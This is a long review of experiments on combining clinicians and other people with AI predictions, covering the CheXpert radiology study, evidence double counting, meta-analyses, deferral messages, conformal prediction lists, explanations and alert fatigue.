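Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese healthcare group. A case could appear in four forms:

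- the X-ray alone;
- the X-ray with a model's predictions;
- the X-ray with the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results;
- the X-ray with both.

The predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but had no access to the patient's history, which can change what an image means. For example, a white patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate CheXpert was and saw its predictions for 50 example patients.

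Agarwal and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it, but comparing different patients makes the results noisier. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed each patient once, with 15 patients in each form. In the second, the 33 Vietnamese radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in all four forms, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them.

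For each condition, the radiologist gave a probability and recommended whether to treat or follow up. Five experienced chest specialists had read every case, and a condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with expert opinion. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and where tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill.

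### Good advice without better diagnoses

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgment would have reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the patient's history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdict. Though small, this gain supports the argument that people can make good use of information a model lacks.

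The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Predictions helped when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate. A radiologist who used all her information correctly would not do worse on average after seeing a prediction, because she could ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have misjudged what the predictions meant.

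Some other experiments have found that predictions help. In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, 12 physicians read 230 chest X-rays twice, four weeks apart, and a commercial product raised their average AUROC from 0.861 to 0.886. With a model's help, the 111 radiologists in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* scored 619 points instead of 597 and finished about 40% faster. However, they always read the assisted cases second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *The virtual reference radiologist* reports correct diagnoses in 78.3% of assisted readings and 75.4% of unassisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

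Even the data from Agarwal and colleagues look slightly better for the model when the analysis goes beyond the two broad groups of findings in their main results. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) counts all 15 findings for which CheXpert made predictions, and the share of correct judgments rises from 90.1% to 90.6% when radiologists see the prediction. The benefit of showing radiologists a prediction is probably small and depends on the product, but it isn't always zero.

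### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. They described the radiologists' behaviour as

log odds after the prediction = b × evidence in the prediction + d × log odds before it.

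The evidence in the prediction is the logarithm of the factor by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal user gives full weight to this evidence (b = 1) and to her own judgment (d = 1), and counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. For the radiologists, b was about 0.26 and d about 0.88, so they gave CheXpert much too little weight compared with their own judgment.

This error reduces the benefit of good advice but doesn't make the advice harmful. If a prediction should move a radiologist's estimate from 30% to 60% and she moves it only to 40%, she is still closer to the right answer than before.

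The harm comes from another error. The radiologists treated CheXpert's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain lung disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow gets odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. If the model has detected the same shadow and nothing else, it also gives 31%, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies by 4 again and gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%.

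In a second case, the model has also detected that the shadow has a sharp edge, which she overlooked. A sharp edge is half as common in shadows caused by the disease as in harmless ones, so it halves the odds to 2 to 9, and the model gives 18%. The model has used everything she saw and more, so she should lower her estimate from 31% to 18%. But she takes the prediction as evidence for the disease, because 18% is higher than the 10% for patients in general. She doubles her odds and raises her estimate to 47%.

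| | Shadow only | Shadow and sharp edge |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the prediction | 31% | 31% |
| Model's prediction | 31% | 18% |
| Correct combination | 31% | 18% |
| Radiologist who treats the prediction as independent | 64% | 47% |
| The same radiologist, but with b = 0.26 | 39% | 35% |

The last row shows that giving the model too little weight limits the damage from double counting, but in the second case she still moves in the wrong direction.

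The real radiologists made the same kind of mistake. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the two opinions correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what the theory predicted. In the 25% where ignoring the overlap should have done no harm, CheXpert's prediction moved radiologists closer to the experts by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved them 0.042 further away in the 22.5% where ignoring the overlap should have misled them, and 0.032 further away in the rest, where the theory makes no clear prediction. Averaged over all readings, these effects nearly cancel.

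The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, so the exact weights are less certain than the main results. But a formula in which radiologists ignore the overlap fit their answers far better than two alternatives in which they allow for it. More accurate models may not solve the problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that if a model improves by drawing more from the same pool of information, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays about the same.

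### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case: CheXpert alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. For each level of CheXpert's probability, they picked the option with the lowest value of

m × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time,

where m is the cost of a missed disease in dollars. A reading cost $10. A false alarm counted about half as much as a miss, which is the ratio that the radiologists' own recommendations implied.

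Having a radiologist decide with CheXpert's prediction was seldom the best option. When CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but they still did worse than CheXpert alone and took as long as they did without the prediction. When CheXpert was uncertain, radiologists did better than the model, especially if they didn't see its prediction. For white patches on the lung, the best arrangement would leave almost every case to CheXpert if a miss cost less than $100. Even if a miss were extremely expensive, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

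This approach resembles CoDoC, which defers cases with scores in the middle of a model's range to clinicians, but CoDoC was not compared with a clinician who sees the score. The experiment includes that comparison, and its results are a reason to send people only the case, without the prediction.

The conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors. If they used the prediction without error, it would be best to show it to them in most of the cases they handle, so training that corrected the double counting could reverse the advice, though the experiment did not test such training. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way if they received only the uncertain ones. CheXpert is an old model that used only the image, so the share of cases that a current system should decide alone could be quite different.

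### Which radiologists benefit

Almost half of the radiologists (48%) did improve with the predictions, so a hospital might want to give predictions only to those who benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify them among 140 of the participants. Without predictions, the radiologists' average errors were between about 6 and 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With predictions, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest images and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit.

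A radiologist's accuracy without help did not reliably predict how much she benefited from the model either. A radiologist who happens to do badly on her unassisted cases will probably do better next time, with or without a model. Yu and colleagues avoided mistaking this improvement for a benefit of the model by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship.

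The accuracy of the prediction mattered much more. When CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' probability, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, as it was in only 371 readings, their error rose by almost 17 points. The radiologists evidently could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

Martin reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and found a more useful pattern by considering accuracy and confidence together. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the predictions than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more than others who were equally accurate. This second result is fragile, because it just misses statistical significance if every radiologist counts equally, and clearly misses it with another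 common measure of calibration. For now, a hospital would do better to follow Yu and colleagues' suggestion and test each radiologist with and without the model on realistic cases.

### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined experiments from many fields. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept those that reported the performance of people alone, the model alone and the two together. This left 106 experiments with 370 results. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

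| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the model was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

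In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of answers, as radiologists and moderators usually do. People working with a model did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text, but only 34 results came from such tasks, and the average gain could be due to chance.

The last two rows show the clearest pattern, which one set of experiments illustrates. The experiments used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly on their own and 90% with the model's help, so the combination beat both. For fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so using the model's answers directly would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model, though they did not test this explanation.

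The averages cover very different experiments, and the results varied far more than chance would explain, so a hospital can't use −0.23 to forecast how its own system will perform. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the model's answer and made the final decision. Only three gave people and the model separate parts of the task, and their results were too uncertain to show whether that works better. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that a person with a model is the most accurate option, but it shows little about other ways of combining them.

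### Would people learn to use the model better?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor average partly to the design of the experiments. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or feedback on whether they were right. This gave them little chance to learn when the model was reliable.

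Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 370 results. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people feedback on the correct answers. People working with a model scored slightly above the better of the two alone when they received feedback (g = 0.12) and below it when they did not (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the model also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may help only if people can check over time which kinds of explanation accompany correct answers.

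The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The range of plausible values for each of the two positive averages includes zero, and the average for feedback combined with explanations is based on 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the tasks with feedback may have suited people better. The effect stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments, one at a time. In three studies with records of each decision, people learned to follow a better model only when the task gave them useful clues about its reliability.

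Vaccaro and colleagues are probably right about people who have just started using a model, but Berger and colleagues are right that we can't infer from this how experienced users will do. Experience may still not be enough to make the combination better than the model alone. People in laboratory experiments get feedback immediately after each decision, whereas a radiologist may wait two years to hear of an interval cancer, if she hears of it at all, and a moderator may never receive an authoritative answer.

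People change how they respond to a model's predictions with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a model to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the model's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned to recognise its correct findings or stopped checking.

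### When the prediction is wrong

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model can mislead a careful radiologist. She is worried by fine spikes around a breast lump. The software gives the lump a low cancer score, so she dismisses her concern and reports the lump as probably harmless. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer.

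*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
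|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the effect would probably be different in real screening, because the suggestions didn't come from a real model, they were wrong much more often than those of a product in use would be, and no patient could be harmed.

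A model can also mislead by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without a model's marks. For cancers the model had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the model to 39% with it. Suppose a model marks 80 of 100 cancers and radiologists respond in the same way to the other 20. They would miss about 6 more of those 20 than they would without the model, so the marks would have to help them find at least 6 more of the 80 marked cancers to make up for the loss. The study was small and included unusually many model errors, so the real loss may be lower.

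These results are consistent with the finding that radiologists give a model too little weight. Anyone who gives predictions any weight, even an ideal user, will sometimes follow a wrong one, so a fall in accuracy on wrong predictions doesn't prove that people rely on the model too much overall. We would also need to know how much they gain from correct predictions and how often the model is right. The CheXpert experiment shows that people can give a model too little weight on average and still fail to notice its worst mistakes.

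In another experiment that Sánchez discusses, physicians received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whichever source they were told. A human colleague who gives an opinion before the physician decides could therefore cause some of the same errors as a model.

### Doctors with a language model

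Language models give doctors a written diagnosis instead of a score or a mark on an image. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews in detail, 50 physicians worked through written descriptions of complex patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts then graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

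The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. Sánchez's explanation is that a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on an image, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A more capable model would not make that checking easier, and if doctors kept treating its answers as they treated GPT-4's, the gap between the model alone and the doctor with the model would grow.

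The written cases favour the model in one way, because someone had already examined the patient and selected the facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to do herself. GPT-4's score therefore shows that the physicians made poor use of it on this task, but not that it could have replaced them in a clinic.

A second trial tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group could consult a language model's normal suggestions for six written cases, while the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the cases. The physicians with the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, although consulting the model was optional. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

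Together, the two trials suggest that the doctors had trouble distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. Telling them to trust the model more would help when its suggestions are good and do more harm when they are bad.

### Judging claims and reviews online

Few people who judge online content have a radiologist's training. Their tasks include detecting fake hotel reviews, as in the meta-analysis, and fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether claims were true, and in some conditions they had a model's prediction. The plan for the study's second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each to judge eight claims in every condition.

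Like the radiologists, the participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, not because they underestimated the model's. They also made less effort when the model was confident. In moderation, a confident mistake, for example about a reclaimed slur, would therefore reach a moderator when she is least likely to look closely.

The best policy in the fact-checking experiment let the model decide the claims for which its confidence was high and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the claims this way, and showing people the predictions added a negligible amount. In the radiology experiment, showing uncertain predictions did harm. The results therefore differ on whether to show these predictions, but in both experiments, how cases were divided between the model and people mattered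 much more.

The review and fact-checking tasks have correct answers that researchers can look up, unlike many judgments of toxicity. Moderators who all see the same score may shift their judgments toward it, so predictions could make their decisions more consistent but also hide real disagreement. An experiment to measure this would have to compare how much moderators disagree with each other, and how often they match the majority, when they see the score and when they don't.

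### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the CheXpert experiment, and the physician Eric Topol conclude from results like these that hospitals should give radiologists and AI systems separate roles. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the editorial in which they proposed this. Rajpurkar says that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence", because radiologists know neither when to trust the software nor when to trust themselves.

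They propose three arrangements. In the first, the software starts, for instance by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist interprets the image first, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the hospital divides the cases: the software handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A hospital could also switch between arrangements. For example, a trauma centre might have the software go first on chest X-rays at night but have radiologists go first when they are teaching.

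The experiments mainly support dividing the cases between the model and people. The CheXpert and fact-checking results both favour this, although the researchers calculated the best division from their data and did not test it in a hospital or on a platform. Dividing the cases also means that the model assesses some patients without a radiologist, so someone else has to be responsible for its errors in those cases.

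The evidence for splitting the work on each case is weaker. Radiologists in the CheXpert experiment benefited from the patient's history, which is a reason to have software prepare it for them. But they received the original notes and results, not a summary. If the software leaves out a persistent cough, the radiologist may mistake pneumonia for cancer, and she would have no prediction to disagree with. Rajpurkar and Topol therefore want hospitals to test each arrangement in pilot programmes that measure accuracy, working time and patient outcomes.

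## Experiments on how the model should ask

After a hospital or platform chooses which cases to hand over to a human reviewer, it must decide what the reviewer sees, when she sees it and what she has to answer. These choices can change her accuracy by several percentage points. Some experiments on these choices included clinicians, but many of the participants were members of the public recruited online, and none were professional moderators.

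### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photos from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photos that a model had deferred. A photo came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. The researchers chose the photos so that the prediction was right for exactly half.

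People were most accurate when they saw the notice alone, judging 61.9% of photos correctly, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Showing the prediction, with or without the notice, lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already agreed with most of the correct predictions before seeing them, so those predictions could change few answers. On the photos that the model got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. If these effects stayed the same, a prediction would have to be right more than 63% of the time to help. The model was right about only 57.7% of all the photos it deferred, so its predictions would probably have done slight harm even if the researchers had not split them equally between right and wrong.

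Doctors often have several questions about one patient, and a model may defer on only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of people with acute respiratory failure and decided separately whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They judged three patients without a model and then six with one. About half the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers would withhold the prediction.

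| | No model | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed about 11 more when the model deferred than when they had no model. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion. They may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or concentrated on the diseases for which they saw a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues did not test either explanation. The rise in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

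This is a problem for simulations such as the CoDoC replay, which leave out any effect of the deferral itself on radiologists. The wildlife experiment suggests that a deferral notice can make people more accurate, while the hospital experiment suggests that it can make them miss more disease. The results may differ because the hospital's model answered some questions about a patient and deferred on others. Hiding all the model's predictions until the clinician has decided about the deferred disease might help.

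### Judging before or after seeing the prediction

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied how the timing of a model's predictions affected 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the model's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the predictions and could then revise them.

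The radiologists who saw the predictions from the start reported 71% of the findings the model flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. Those who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the model. They took no more time overall, but they found the model less useful.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with the predictions shown first and 90% with them shown later. The model alone reached 94%. A difference appears for findings that radiologists rarely disagree on, where the correct answer is most reliable.

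| | Predictions shown first | Radiologist judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing a prediction first gained 2 points when it was right and lost 4 when it was wrong, so on average it helps only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Most medical products are right far more often than that over all their cases, but they may not be over the cases they defer. Two-thirds is a very rough guide, because the figures come from only 19 people and the differences could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies with lay participants. Judging first improved results marginally in one, made no difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third.

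If people rarely revise their judgments, a prediction shown after they have made one has little effect, good or bad. The safety net in the German screening viewer partly avoids this problem because the radiologist has to respond to its alert.

People may also revise more easily when their answer is a number, because they can move from, say, 40% to 50% without conceding that they were wrong. A radiologist who has answered "no" can only keep her answer or reverse it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. With the model's advice, they moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the model's, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

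### A list of possible answers

The simplest way to convey a model's uncertainty is to show its probability for each prediction. These probabilities are often inaccurate, though, and radiologists in the CheXpert experiment also misjudged what they meant. Conformal prediction instead gives a list of possible answers that gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases. The hospital chooses how often the lists must contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time.

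Suppose that a model gives probabilities for four causes of a shadow on the lung. Following the recipe in Paat and Shen (2025), *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, the hospital would build its lists in four steps:

1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose images the model did not train on.
2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
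3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose that this score is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Cancer | Scar | Tuberculosis | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | pneumonia |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | pneumonia, cancer |
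| C | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | all four |

At least 90% of such lists will contain the right diagnosis, on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This requires only that the new patients resemble the 99 old ones.

This guarantee covers lists in general, not any particular list, as *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) points out. If 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and 20% are hard, the lists could be right for 95% of the easy patients and only 70% of the hard ones, and still be right for 90% of patients overall. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) reads too much into the guarantee when it takes a 95% list containing diseases B and D to mean that the patient has one of them with 95% probability.

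If the model handles the easy patients alone, the doctor sees only the hard ones, and lists meant to be right 90% of the time are right only 70% of the time. The hospital should therefore build the lists using past cases that the model would have deferred to a doctor.

Rare diseases cause a similar problem, because a program that listed only "healthy" for everybody would nearly always be right. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, a paper on diagnosing Parkinson's disease, handles this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis.

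Lists are most useful when there are many possible answers. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied them to several kinds of cancer classification. When the model's first choice was wrong, the list contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the list showed that the uncertainty was about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so her doctor would know which laboratory test to order. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic, a list with both answers gives a moderator no more information than a deferral notice. A list would be more helpful if the moderator had to decide which of a dozen rules a post breaks.

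### What people do with the lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal lists on 450 people online. The participants identified objects in photos, emotions in Reddit comments and types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers and some saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal lists in all three tasks.

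For the Reddit comments, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three fixed answers. The model's first choice alone was right 67.2% of the time, so the platform would have done better without the people. When the researchers lengthened the conformal lists from 2.49 to 2.77 answers on average, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%, probably because fewer lists had only one answer.

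A single prediction with its probability can work better than a list when the model is reliable. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label images from 1,000 categories. Some images were blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. When the model still found these altered images easy, people were right 89.6% of the time with a single prediction and 79.5% with a conformal list. The results were different for the altered images that the model found hard:

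| What people saw | Accuracy where lists averaged 30 answers | Accuracy where lists averaged 91 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One prediction with its probability | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten predictions with their probabilities | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 45.1% | 51.1% |

A single prediction made people less accurate than no prediction, as it did with the deferred wildlife photos. The conformal lists helped a lot on one group of images, but a list of 91 answers was no better than no list. The model here was still right often enough for the lists to be useful, which is not guaranteed on unfamiliar images.

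People do even better if they have to choose from the list, according to *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), which collected answers from 2,751 people. Those who could pick an answer outside the list were less accurate, because the times they were right to leave the list did not make up for the times they were wrong to. A hospital could hardly require doctors to choose from the list. A doctor who sees that the right diagnosis is missing would have to choose a wrong one, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard a high-risk system's output.

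The lists also leave out information that a doctor may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. The list for patient B would be the same if pneumonia and cancer each had a probability of 0.40. A doctor deciding whether a biopsy is worth the risk needs to know how likely cancer is, and the list doesn't include that probability.

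The best evidence on clinicians favours giving one recommendation over several options, although the study did not test conformal lists. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible combination.

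| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Best treatment if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the model's errors. Physicians given a single recommendation also did better than those given no advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

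The recommendations were poor, but the physicians often improved them by choosing a similar treatment, such as slightly more fluid. This may be why a bad recommendation did less harm here than a bad prediction about a wildlife photo. Unlike the answer to a yes-or-no question, a treatment plan can be nearly right, so a physician can improve it with a small change.

### Explaining the prediction

An explanation might let a reviewer recognise a bad prediction. The group that ran the hospital deferral experiment tested this in an earlier trial with 457 clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Without a model, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which areas of the X-ray had influenced its prediction.

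For some patients, the same clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. The model's heat maps often marked areas unrelated to the disease, so they should have helped clinicians notice the bias. But when clinicians also saw the heat maps, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference could be due to chance. A heat map shows which areas a prediction was based on, but not whether those areas are good evidence for it. The meta-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations help more when people also learn whether their decisions were right, which these clinicians did not.

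### Asking for one missing fact

A model may lack only one fact, such as whether a patient has a fever or whether two commenters are friends. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that asks a person for the missing information and then makes the decision itself.

Deferral can waste information that the person and the model have. Suppose that four diseases are equally common. An X-ray can only distinguish A or B from C or D, and the patient's history can only distinguish A or C from B or D. A model that has only the X-ray is right half the time, and so is a doctor who knows only the history. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, because it only chooses whose guess to accept. A model that had both the X-ray and the history would always be right.

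The proposed system has an ordinary model f, which uses the case x, and an enriched model g, which also uses the person's answer h. It asks a question only if

expected loss of f(x) − expected loss of g(x, h) > τ,

where τ is just high enough to keep the number of questions within a set limit. Suppose that an answer would reduce the expected loss on one comment from 0.45 to 0.40, and on another from 0.30 to 0.05. If the moderator has time for one question, the system should ask about the second comment, although the model is less certain about the first. Learning to defer is the special case in which the person gives a complete answer and g simply repeats it.

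Engineers can train g first and the rest afterwards, or train everything together. Joint training is guaranteed to find an error-free combination if the allowed models include one, a guarantee the early deferral losses lacked. Training in stages made the system rely too much on the person, so it did badly when it could ask few questions. Adding a penalty for each question largely corrected this.

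Pugnana and colleagues tested the system on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled for four conditions by at least three doctors. The system had to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the simulated expert gave only a yes-or-no opinion, asking worked no better than deferring. When the system received the share of doctors who had seen each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral. However, it was then asking the expert about 90% of the X-rays, and it beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it asked about at least 95%.

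Even this comparison gives asking an advantage, because the shares summarise the opinions of at least three doctors, while deferral used one simulated opinion drawn from them. No real person answered a question, so the experiment can't show whether a short question saves time or whether people answer it accurately. Asking is promising for facts that a person can check quickly. But a nurse who reports a fever has not reviewed the diagnosis, so an organisation that needs a person to be able to change the outcome would have to arrange that separately.

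### Too many alerts and too few targets

Hospital software has warned doctors about drug doses and interactions for decades. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were sensible, because the alert was trivial or the doctor already knew about the risk. But people who have dismissed many useless alerts can start to dismiss the useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. This could be partly because patients who trigger many reminders are more complicated to treat. A system can reduce the burden by grading its alerts and interrupting only for the most serious, as one system in Kenyan clinics does.

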